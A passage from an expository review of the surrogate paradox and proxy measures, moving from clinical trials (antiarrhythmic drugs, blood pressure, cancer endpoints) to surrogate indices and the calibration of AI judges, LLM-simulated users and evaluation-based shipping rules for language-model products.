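The drug corrects the rhythm of almost all resilient patients, but they would nearly all have survived anyway. For vulnerable patients a normal rhythm is a matter of life and death, and the drug takes it away from some of them. So the patients who gain on M are resilient, and the patients for whom M matters are vulnerable. The average effects are:

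- T on M: 0.3 × (−0.19) + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.622
- M on Y: 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.301
- T on Y: 0.3 × (−0.19 × 0.98) + 0.7 × (0.97 × 0.01) = −0.049

Survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. That drop of 4.9 percentage points happens to be close to the 4.8 points in the real trial.

Without the hidden factor, the effect of T on Y would be the product of the two positive effects. For every 1,000 patients, the drug gives a normal rhythm to a net 622 more. If those 622 were representative of all patients, a normal rhythm would save 30.1% of them, or about 187 people, and the effect of T on Y would be 0.622 × 0.301 = 0.187. Yin and colleagues note that for a strong surrogate without confounding, this product gives the size of the effect on Y as well as its sign.

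With the hidden factor, the multiplication still works within each group but fails for the averages. The general formula for a strong surrogate is

average effect of T on Y = (average effect of T on M) × (average effect of M on Y) + C

where C is the covariance, across groups, between the effect of T on M and the effect of M on Y. Here C is −0.236, because the group with the larger gain on M has much less to gain from it, and 0.187 − 0.236 = −0.049. Two separate experiments could estimate both averages perfectly and still miss C. One would randomise the drug and record rhythm, and the other would somehow randomise rhythm and record survival, but neither would show whether the same patients respond in both.

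### Three routes to the paradox

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways a surrogate can mislead, which MacCormick and colleagues summarise as questions to ask before relying on a surrogate. VanderWeele's version of the paradox is slightly broader than Chen and colleagues' because it requires only that M and Y be positively associated, not that M cause Y.

**Could the treatment harm Y directly, without going through M?** Ma and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a heart-rhythm disorder but can also cause serious bleeding. If M is avoiding a stroke and Y is survival, the drug can improve M in a patient and still kill that patient. Someone who knew exactly how strokes affect survival could still miss the risk of bleeding.

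Confounding can make a measure M rise with the target Y across patients even when raising M harms Y. Suppose M = T + U and Y = U − 0.2M, where T is the treatment and U is some aspect of general health. Within either arm of a trial, patients with one more point of M have 0.8 more points of Y because their underlying health is better. But a treatment that raises M by one point lowers Y by 0.2. Randomising T does not remove the confounding between M and Y, because U still affects both.

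**Could the treatment change M in different people from those whose Y depends on M?** VanderWeele calls this a lack of transitivity, and Chen and colleagues give a clear example. Yin and colleagues attribute the same example to confounding, since a hidden factor affects both rhythm (M) and survival (Y). Both descriptions are right, but rhythm does have a positive causal effect on survival in the example, so better evidence of that effect would not have prevented the mistake.

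If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", we can be more confident in the surrogate. The answers depend on judgement and background knowledge, and a "yes" does not prove that the surrogate will mislead.

The arrhythmia trial's investigators did not know how the drugs killed, but a harmful direct effect seems the most likely explanation. They enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, which would have screened out most people whose beats the drug made worse. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a two-valued strong surrogate, the share of people whose Y the treatment makes worse is at most the share whose M it makes worse plus the share for whom a better M is itself harmful. (This limit can fail when M has three or more levels.) So if the suppression lasted and suppression itself harmed nobody, drugs that acted only by suppressing the beats could not have killed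 anyone. A harmful direct effect would also make it easier to explain the deaths after a new heart attack with shock, 11 on the drugs and 3 on placebo.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together prevent the paradox:

1. Among people with the same treatment, higher M goes with better Y.
2. At every cut-off, the treatment makes it at least as likely that M exceeds the cut-off.
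3. At every level of M, treated people do better than untreated people.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can turn the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we keep everyone's M the same but give the people at each level of M the outcomes that treated people have at that level. Condition 3 implies that the average of Y rises. Second, we change the distribution of M to match the treated group's. Conditions 1 and 2 imply that the average of Y does not fall. The average now equals the treated group's, so the treatment helps overall.

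Chen and colleagues' example meets the first two conditions but violates the third. Among people with an abnormal rhythm, 97% of the untreated survive but only 10% of the treated do, because nearly all of the untreated are resilient and 90% of the treated are vulnerable. The Prentice criterion fails for the same reason, even though the drug affects survival only through rhythm. A trial that recorded deaths would reveal all this, but it would also reveal the harm directly, without a surrogate.

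Yin and colleagues derived a condition that does not need any outcomes under the new treatment. It applies to strong surrogates, with M and Y each either 0 or 1, and uses three pieces of information:

- M and Y together under the old treatment (T = 0), from an earlier study
- M under both treatments, from a new randomised trial
- the average causal effect of M on Y, written γ, from some other source

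They obtained it by linear programming, but the part that matters most here has a short derivation.

Start with survival under the new treatment. Treated people with M = 1 have the same outcome as if someone had set their M to 1. At worst, everyone who still has M = 0 is a person whom M = 1 would have kept alive and who dies without it. So

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) − P(M = 0 | T = 1)

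Under the old treatment, some survivors have M = 1 and the others have M = 0. Those with M = 0 would also survive if everyone's M were set to 0, so there cannot be more of them than there would be survivors in that case:

P(Y = 1 | T = 0) ≤ P(Y = 1, M = 1 | T = 0) + P(Y = 1 | do(M = 0))

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

effect of T on Y ≥ γ − P(M = 0 | T = 1) − P(Y = 1, M = 1 | T = 0)

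If γ is larger than the sum of the two probabilities, the new treatment must improve Y on average. Under the full result, it is also enough for γ to exceed 2P(Y = 1, M = 1 | T = 0) + P(Y = 0, M = 0 | T = 0).

In the antiarrhythmic example, 7.0% of treated people still have an abnormal rhythm, and 30.2% of untreated people have a normal rhythm and survive. The threshold is therefore 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372, and the alternative threshold is 0.624. Since γ is 0.301, below both thresholds, the data do not rule out the paradox. The data are consistent with the drug lowering survival by as much as 0.071, and its true effect is −0.049. In another of Yin and colleagues' examples, γ is 0.575, above the threshold of 0.486, so a researcher could conclude that the treatment helps without observing any outcomes under it.

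When γ falls short of the threshold, the treatment may still be beneficial. Yin and colleagues proved, however, that there is then always some causal model with the paradox that fits the same data. In their illustration, γ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and a treatment lowers M by 0.2 in one half of the population and raises it by 0.4 in the other half. Two models fit the data equally well:

| | Effect of M on Y, first half | Effect of M on Y, second half | Average effect of T on Y |
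|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.14 |
| Model B | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.10 |

The treatment benefits both halves of the population in model A and harms both in model B. (In the published table for model A, one probability, printed as 0.40, appears to be a misprint for 0.04, but the results given here match the paper's.) Yin and colleagues also proved that knowing only that γ is positive cannot rule out the paradox, whatever the other data are.

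If the treatment may also affect Y directly, the condition becomes stricter, and the effect of M on Y among treated people has to exceed P(Y = 1 | T = 0) + P(M = 0 | T = 1). In the antiarrhythmic example, this sum is 0.974 + 0.070 = 1.044, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. A surrogate can hardly ever pass this test when most people do well without the new treatment, because M can then help only a few people, while an unsuspected direct effect could harm many.

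### Blood pressure as a surrogate for survival

Yin and colleagues applied their condition to blood pressure, which regulators in many countries accept as a basis for approving drugs. The new treatment was the intensive therapy in the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to a systolic pressure target below 120 (intensive therapy) or below 140 (standard therapy). After a year, pressure averaged 119.3 in the intensive group and 133.5 in the standard group. Yin and colleagues took survival under standard therapy from an earlier British study of diabetes patients. M = 1 meant that a patient did not have high blood pressure after one year, and Y = 1 meant that the patient was alive after ten years.

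For γ, Yin and colleagues took an estimate that high blood pressure causes 13.5% of deaths worldwide, assumed the same share for people with diabetes, and assumed a death rate of 10%, which gives γ = 0.0135. If the therapy affects survival only through blood pressure, its effect on ten-year survival could then be anywhere from −0.331 to +0.165. To exclude harm, γ would have to exceed 0.688. If direct effects are possible, the range widens to between −0.835 and +0.165, and the required effect of M on Y rises to 0.927. Yin and colleagues point out that no ordinary disease could produce an effect that large, and recommend also recording long-term deaths.

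The lower limits describe the worst hidden factor that would fit the numbers, so they are not evidence that lowering blood pressure is dangerous. A model in which a third of patients die because of treatment is hard to believe. But without further assumptions, the recorded blood pressures, the old survival data and γ can establish little. Doctors who rely on blood pressure therefore need biological knowledge that makes extreme hidden factors implausible, or evidence from many earlier trials that measured both blood pressure and survival.

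### Using a surrogate in the next study

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers the most common practical situation, in which Study A measured both M and Y but Study B measures only M. Researchers can check the three conditions for avoiding the paradox in Study A, but not in Study B, where treated patients may do worse at the same level of M. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, abandoning a treatment because it did not improve M when it would have helped patients. Besides checking the conditions, researchers in this line of work ask how far Study B can depart from Study A before the paradox becomes a serious risk. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) criticises existing methods of calculating that risk for relying on strong assumptions, such as additive linear relationships and jointly normal measures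 and outcomes.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, deal with uncertainty about individuals. Write ΔM for the change that the treatment makes to a person's measure and ΔY for the change it makes to that person's outcome. In the simplest version, one predicts ΔY by β × ΔM, where β is a number to be chosen. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the average squared error by

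2β × E[ΔM × ΔY] − β² × E[ΔM²]

The difficulty is that ΔM × ΔY expands to

M(1)Y(1) + M(0)Y(0) − M(1)Y(0) − M(0)Y(1)

A trial can estimate the averages of the first two products but not of the other two, which each combine a person's score under one treatment with the same person's outcome under the other. Liu and colleagues consider a range of values that these two averages could take and choose the β with the best worst case. If E[ΔM × ΔY] could be either positive or negative, the safest choice is β = 0, which means ignoring the surrogate. The method therefore sometimes discards a surrogate that would have predicted well. They use it to evaluate the change in kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years.

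Doctors may also use a surrogate to decide which patients to treat. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that a rule designed to maximise M can harm every patient even when M and Y are highly correlated. Suppose patients' underlying health H has a standard deviation of 1, and let M = H + 0.1T and Y = H − 0.1T. If half the patients get the treatment at random, M and Y correlate at above 0.99, because both mostly reflect H. But the treatment raises M and lowers Y for everyone, so a rule that maximises M treats everyone and leaves them all worse off.

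If the treatment's effects on M and Y have the same sign for every kind of patient, the surrogate is safe when there is enough treatment for everybody, but the same paper shows that it can fail under a limited budget. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients and only enough treatment for half of them. The treatment raises M by 2 and Y by 1 in the first group, and it raises M by 1 and Y by 10 in the second. A doctor who gives priority to the largest gains in M treats everyone in the first group, which raises the average of Y across all patients by 0.5. Choosing patients at random would have raised it by 2.75, and treating the second group would have raised it by 5.

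## Can past experiments or a few true outcomes make a proxy safe to use?

One trial can show that a treatment raised M and that patients with higher M did better, but not whether the next treatment that raises M will also raise Y. Researchers can study that more directly if they have many past experiments that measured both outcomes. They treat each experiment as one data point, made up of its effect on M and its effect on Y, and check whether the experiments with larger effects on M also had larger effects on Y. If so, M has trial-level surrogacy. Researchers usually measure this with R², the squared correlation between the two effects, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

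### Evidence from cancer trials

A measure can predict which patients will do better without predicting which treatments will help them. Buyse, Saad and colleagues give an example from breast cancer in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022). Many patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour, and a patient has a "pathological complete response" if the pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed. In 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had relapses and deaths at less than half the rate of the others. But how much a drug raised the response rate barely predicted how much it delayed relapse or death (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

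Disease-free survival (M), the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, did much better as a proxy for overall survival (Y) in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, R² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00) after the analysts left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using M could halve the wait for results.

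By a common convention in cancer research, a trial-level correlation of at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72) is strong and one of 0.7 or less (R² of about 0.49) is weak. Complete response falls far short of the cut-off for a strong correlation. Disease-free survival passes it, although its interval extends below the cut-off. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced cancer, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) have not been acceptable surrogates for overall survival in most of the solid tumours assessed with pooled patient data.

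A surrogate can also pass validation and later fail. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials found an R² of 0.98 between progression-free survival and overall survival, at a time when patients had few options once their cancer had grown. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. By then more patients could get an effective second treatment, so how long the first one held back the cancer mattered less to how long they lived.

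Direct effects and confounding, which can produce the surrogate paradox, can also make the two kinds of evidence disagree. Buyse and colleagues add a third explanation, which they consider arguably the most important: doctors see M and act on it. If a patient has no complete response, the doctor may prescribe more aggressive treatment after surgery. More patients on a drug with a low response rate then get the aggressive treatment, and survival may end up the same as with a better drug. This can happen even if M lies on the causal path from the drug to survival.

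### Why agreement within an experiment is not enough

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, is an intervention. M is the score on an offline evaluation, in which a grader scores the system's answers to test questions without involving users. Y is an outcome among real users. To measure the effect on Y, the company runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. The company needs to know when it can skip this test.

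The Prentice criterion requires that the treatment add nothing to the prediction of Y once M is known, but meeting it does not answer this question. Schultzberg uses two simple constructions to prove that the criterion neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it.

In the first, every experiment satisfies the Prentice criterion. The equations are

M = dT + noise and Y = bM + noise

so T affects Y only through M. Across experiments, d is 1 or 2 at random. The effect on Y, which is b × d, is +1 or −1 at random, whatever the value of d. Anyone who studied a single experiment would find a flawless surrogate. But a change that raises M by 2 is as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1, and the chance is one half in both cases, because what a point of M is worth differs from one experiment to the next.

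In the second, the equations are

M = dT + noise and Y = dT + separate noise

with a different d in each experiment. The effect on M now always equals the effect on Y, so M is a perfect guide to the next change. Yet the Prentice criterion fails in every experiment. M is only a noisy record of dT, so someone who already knows M can still predict Y better by also knowing T.

Developers usually validate an evaluation by checking that an AI judge agrees with people about individual answers or that a benchmark ranks models as people do. Neither check compares a change's effect on the score with its effect on the intended result, so neither can replace a record of past experiments.

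### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Suppose a change moves the offline score by x, and the team will accept a risk α of making the wrong call. Schultzberg's rule is:

- **Ship** the change without an A/B test if the probability that its effect on Y is zero or negative, given x, is at most α.
- **Kill** it if the probability that its effect on Y is positive, given x, is at most α.
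- **Test** it on users in all other cases.

To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that past and future changes come from the same population and that their true effects, τ_M and τ_Y, are jointly normal. Let μ_M and μ_Y be the average effects, and let σ² be the variance of the sampling error in x. Given x, the effect on Y is then normal with

mean = μ_Y + (x − μ_M) × Cov(τ_M, τ_Y) / (Var(τ_M) + σ²)

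variance = Var(τ_Y) − Cov(τ_M, τ_Y)² / (Var(τ_M) + σ²)

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support assistant. M is the share of test tickets that a judge considers correctly resolved. Y is the share of real tickets resolved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week. Past changes raised M by an average of 0.5 percentage points (standard deviation 2) and Y by an average of 0.05 (standard deviation 0.3). R² is 0.6, and the error in x has a standard deviation of 1. The predicted effect on Y, in percentage points, is then 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.216.

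For a risk of at most 10%, this prediction has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which requires x to be at least 2.94. The team ships the 14% of changes that meet this threshold, drops the 6% with x below −3.02 and runs A/B tests on the other 80%. The risk is 10% at the shipping threshold and lower above it, so about 5% of the shipped changes fail to help users. If the error in x doubles, the shipping threshold rises to 5.18. Past experiments, however many there are, can't make up for a noisy score on the new change.

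### What can go wrong when estimating the relationship

The team has to estimate R² from a log of past A/B tests, and the log contains only estimated effects. Sampling error increases the spread of the estimates. If the errors in M and Y are uncorrelated, it leaves their covariance unchanged. In a long log, the squared correlation therefore approaches

[Var(τ_M) / (Var(τ_M) + error variance of M)] × [Var(τ_Y) / (Var(τ_Y) + error variance of Y)] × R²

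In the example, typical past estimates have error variances of 1 for M and 0.09 for Y. The two fractions are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, so the value computed from the log is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that used this number uncorrected might discard a useful measure. To correct it, the team subtracts the average error variances from the observed variances before computing the correlation.

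This correction can make things worse if the errors are correlated, for instance because the team scored the same user sessions that the A/B test measured. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes failed to help, more than the promised maximum of 10%. The correction is also risky when the log contains only changes that passed an earlier screening, because screening narrows the spread of scores. Subtracting the full error variance can then remove more spread than the log contains, in which case the usual repair gives an R² of 1.

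Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose effects on M and Y are unrelated among prompt edits and among model swaps, but model swaps do better on both, on average. Large effects on M then go with large effects on Y in the combined log. Schultzberg constructs a case where R² is 0 within each kind and 0.81 overall. In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind and 0.02 for the other, and the combined figure of 0.27 was far from both. If a team had applied the combined rule to the second kind with a limit of 5%, 10.6% of the changes it shipped would not have helped.

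Analysts can define narrow classes of change before looking at the data, but each class then has fewer past experiments. In Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the logs with 100 experiments produced a rule that exceeded its 5% limit, compared with 6% of the logs with 400. Analysts also can't establish from a log that a new kind of change belongs with the old ones. Drug developers have the same problem when a drug works by a new mechanism.

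Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, the data contained 183 interventions, each comparing two headlines. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. Y was the share of visitors who clicked. Sampling error was modest, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The fitted shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test.

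It is unsurprising that clarity did not predict clicks, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The example is therefore weak evidence about AI judges in general, but it illustrates how the rule falls back on real experiments when M is uninformative.

### How the rule hides later changes, and how audits reveal them

The team stops measuring Y for the changes it ships once it starts using the rule. In the support example, A/B tests now cover only changes with x between about −3 and 2.9. If developers find ways to produce large gains on the evaluation without helping customers, the resulting harm will come mostly from changes above 2.9, which nobody tests. Schultzberg proves that the results of A/B tests between the thresholds are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100%. Analyzing those tests alone therefore cannot confirm that the rule's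 guarantee still holds.

In one simulation, the relationship changed midway through, so that pushing the true effect on M beyond 2 points began to reduce the benefit to users. The team went on shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those no longer helped, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Because x is noisy, a few of the affected changes reached A/B tests, but a statistical monitor on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

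The remedy is to still run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. Random selection makes these audited changes representative of everything the team ships. In the support example, they should raise Y by 0.38 points on average, and a persistent shortfall means the relationship has changed. When the simulated team audited 40% of the changes that the rule would ship, the same monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of proposals. The team then correctly went back to testing every change, since no rule based on M alone could have brought the failure rate below 21%.

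An audit does not have to delay a launch, since the team can release the change and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison. Auditing a smaller share costs less but takes longer to reveal a problem. Schultzberg leaves open what share is best.

### Combining several early outcomes into one index

Trial-level surrogacy needs past experiments that recorded Y, and these may not exist if Y takes decades to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, instead combine two datasets that each lack something. One is an experiment that recorded the treatment and several early outcomes, but not Y. The other is a set of observational records with the same early outcomes and Y, but no information about the treatment. The method has three steps:

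1. In the observational records, fit a model that predicts Y from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of treated and untreated people. The difference is the estimated effect on Y.

With a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's coefficient in the prediction, then adding the results. To estimate how smaller classes affect high-school graduation, for example, one could weight their effects on maths and reading scores by each score's coefficient in a model that predicts graduation.

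The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given people's recorded characteristics. The early outcomes together must satisfy the Prentice criterion. The relation between the early outcomes and Y must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two datasets cannot refute these assumptions, because they don't record both the treatment and Y for anyone. If Y can take any value, a violation can cause an arbitrarily large error.

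Using several early outcomes makes the Prentice criterion more plausible, because a treatment often affects the final outcome in more than one way. It also gives some protection against gaming. Suppose the observational records come from informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index built on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Time spent on the seller's website would probably distinguish the two kinds of advertisement, at least until advertisers found a way to raise that too.

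Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. They treated Riverside county, with 5,445 participants, as the experiment and set aside its later outcomes. The observational records came from 13,725 people in three other places. The outcome Y was the average employment rate over nine years, and the early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

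| Estimated effect on employment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index, first quarter only | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 |
| Average effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 |
| Actual effect over nine years | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded, so anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overstated it by almost a factor of two. The index avoided this error because the observational records showed how long early jobs tend to last.

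Because the Riverside data were complete, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of early outcomes, knowing who had received the training no longer helped to predict Y, as the Prentice criterion requires. But comparability failed, because people in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. The estimate could still be accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the treated and untreated averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, though a gap that varied with the early outcomes would not have cancelled.

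In a real application, nobody would know that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Such a library would rely on evidence from past experiments, so users would still have to judge whether the next programme resembles the earlier ones.

### How an AI judge can reverse the sign of an effect

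An AI judge can be more generous to one system than to another, and the error can be large enough to turn a decline into an apparent improvement. Suppose a new system gives fewer good answers than the old one, but writes in a style that the judge tends to approve:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 70% | 65% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 95% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 10% | 30% |
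| Measured pass rate | 66% | 72.25% |

The old system's pass rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66, and the new system's is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.7225. The score rises by about 6 points even though quality drops by 5.

If the judge had treated the new system as it treated the old one, the score would have changed by (0.90 − 0.10) × (−5) = −4 points, which is smaller than the true change but in the same direction. The judge's extra leniency towards the new system adds 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.1025, or about 10 points. The change of system therefore affects M by a route that bypasses Y.

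A larger test set would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong difference more precisely. Even a small bias can reverse the result. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a real gain of 2 points is measured as a loss of 0.25 because the judge is 3 points less likely to pass good answers from the new system. If a team knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between the systems, it could conclude only that the true effect was between −3.8 and +3.2. Such differences arise in practice, for instance because language models tend to favour their own writing.

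People can fix the problem by labelling a sample of answers from both systems, which reveals how often the judge passes good and bad answers from each. Then

share of good answers = (measured pass rate − pass rate of bad answers) / (pass rate of good answers − pass rate of bad answers)

This gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70 for the old system and (0.7225 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.65 for the new one. Labels from the old system alone would not have been enough.

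### Calibrating a cheap judge and checking each new system

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this idea into a procedure for judges that give scores on a continuous scale. M is the score from a cheap judge, and Y is a better but more expensive assessment, such as an expert's rating. The version they recommend works as follows:

1. Run every system on the same prompts and have the cheap judge score all the answers.
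2. Obtain Y for a small random sample of answers from one base system.
3. Use this sample to fit a function f that converts the judge's score into a predicted Y. The function can also take account of the length of an answer, because judges often reward length for its own sake. The last stage of fitting never lets the prediction fall as the fitted index rises, and it keeps the average prediction equal to the average Y in the sample.
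4. Average the predictions for each system to estimate its quality. Calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting f, so that the result reflects uncertainty about f itself.
5. For each new system, obtain Y for a further sample of perhaps 50 to 200 answers, and test whether the average residual, Y − f, is zero.

The last step works because, for any system,

average Y = average prediction + average residual

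If the average residual is zero, the calibrated score gives the right average for that system, whether or not the Prentice criterion holds. Otherwise, the team should recalibrate with labels from the new system or avoid reporting an absolute level of quality.

In the earlier judge example, 95.5% of the old system's passing answers and 20.6% of its failing answers were good. A developer who applied these rates to the new system, where 72.25% of answers pass, would predict about 75% good answers (0.7225 × 0.955 + 0.2775 × 0.206). The actual figure is 65%, so the average residual is about −0.10. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this only about half the time with 50 labels, but almost always with 200. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the calibration still holds.

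Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They compared the base system, Llama 3.3 70B, with an identical copy run with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a system told to give confusing, low-quality answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the "oracle" that supplied Y was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score. The experiment tested how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not whether either model agrees with people.

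The calibrated scores ordered 94% of pairs of systems correctly, on average across different numbers of prompts and labels. The best case, with about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, reached 99% at roughly a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything. Raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, so most of this accuracy did not come from calibration. One of the five systems was deliberately bad, which presumably made four of the ten pairs easy to order.

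Calibration mattered far more for the margins of error. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but the intervals from raw judge scores never contained it. The raw scores were off by a fairly constant amount, while the intervals were very narrow and reflected only random variation. After calibration, intervals that treated f as exactly known contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in f contained it about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the deliberately bad system.

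The other three comparison systems passed the residual test. The bad one clearly failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the function fitted to the base system's answers scored it far too high. Landesberg and Narayan add that its rank did not change, because its "corrected" value of about 0.48 was still well below the others' values of about 0.75. But with that residual, a corrected value of 0.48 would mean the uncorrected estimate was 0.79, the highest of all. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true value is about 0.17.

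A deliberately bad system is easy to detect, but the test also detected a subtler problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers to programming tasks, the average residual was −0.065, a clear sign that its grades were too high.

The test covers only averages, so a judge that overrates one kind of answer and underrates another can pass if the errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest also checking the residuals separately for low, middle and high scores. In a separate experiment on pairs of answers, they changed the mix of outcomes in the labelled sample used for calibration. The true share was about 51%, and using a sample with a 30% share lowered the estimate by 0.14. The correction based on the judge's pass rates for good and bad answers barely moved, but it was much less precise than calibration when the sample matched the true share.

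The procedure suits outcomes that someone can assess one answer at a time. If Y is whether customers stay for another year, nobody can label a finished answer with it, so the team has to use A/B tests or a surrogate index instead.

### Replacing human participants with simulated ones

Some companies would like to skip the human participants. They prompt a language model to act as a particular kind of user, show it one version of a product, and record its response. Here M is the model's response and Y is what a real person would do. The model's response doesn't cause the person's, so M can be useful only as information about Y.

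A researcher can measure the effect of a change on simulated users as precisely as they like, but the effect on people may differ. The two effects would be the same if the model reproduced human behaviour exactly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) adapts the surrogate index to show that weaker conditions are enough. The researcher needs some human data with both M and Y to learn a function that converts M into Y. Two assumptions of the surrogate index must also hold. The first is surrogacy, which requires the simulated response to satisfy the Prentice criterion among people with the same characteristics. The second is comparability between the human data and the new simulation, whose responses must also fall within the range that the human data cover.

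Under these conditions, a model that clicks on everything twice as often as people do is not a problem, because the conversion removes the difference in scale. But if a new design annoys people in a way that doesn't affect the model's clicks, surrogacy fails and the conversion cannot correct for this.

Randomness in the model's responses causes a further problem. Ask the model the same question twice and it may answer differently, and this noise makes M look less closely related to Y than it is. In a linear model, the estimated effect shrinks to the true effect multiplied by

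V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the model's average response among people with the same characteristics, σ² is the variance of the noise, and K is the number of responses averaged for each person. If V and σ² are equal, a single response yields half the true effect and ten responses yield 91% of it.

Persson and colleagues also used the Upworthy headlines, but they asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the click rate itself and averaged ten predictions for each headline. They looked at 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The raw predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the actual drop. Converting the predictions with a linear function gave a drop of 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods gave 0.072 and 0.079.

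The better of the two flexible methods recovered only 68% of the human effect, and the data are too noisy to tell whether the remaining difference is real. Persson and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that the flexible methods close the gap on the grounds that this difference is within sampling error.

When human outcomes are available for past treatments, researchers can check surrogacy by testing whether the average residual is zero in each group, much as Landesberg and Narayan do for each system. In the Upworthy data, the linear conversion failed a similar test and the flexible ones passed. Persson and colleagues stress, however, that a conversion can pass on old treatments and fail on a new one. A new treatment may affect people in ways the old ones did not, and only human outcomes under that treatment can reveal this. The conditions are therefore hardest to justify for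 novel ideas, where skipping the human experiment would save the most. A model trained on data from similar past experiments is more likely to meet them than one with only general knowledge of how people behave.

Persson and colleagues recommend a small human pilot of the new treatment, with its size chosen by weighing the drawbacks of exposing more people against the expected loss from launching the wrong version. The pilot should be larger when a mistake would cause a large loss, when the new responses overlap little with the human data, or when the treatment is unlike anything tested before. For long-term outcomes, the researcher has to estimate people's short-term behaviour from the simulated responses and then the long-term result from that behaviour, and the assumptions behind both steps have to hold.

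## Will people or systems scored on a measure improve or game it?

People who face a scoring rule can choose how to respond to it. A job applicant preparing for a coding test might become a better programmer or might just memorise old questions. Computer scientists call the study of such choices strategic classification. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts two approaches in this research. One treats every response as gaming and seeks rules that stay accurate regardless. The other allows that a response can improve the target, as when a borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score also becomes more creditworthy.

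### A response is an intervention

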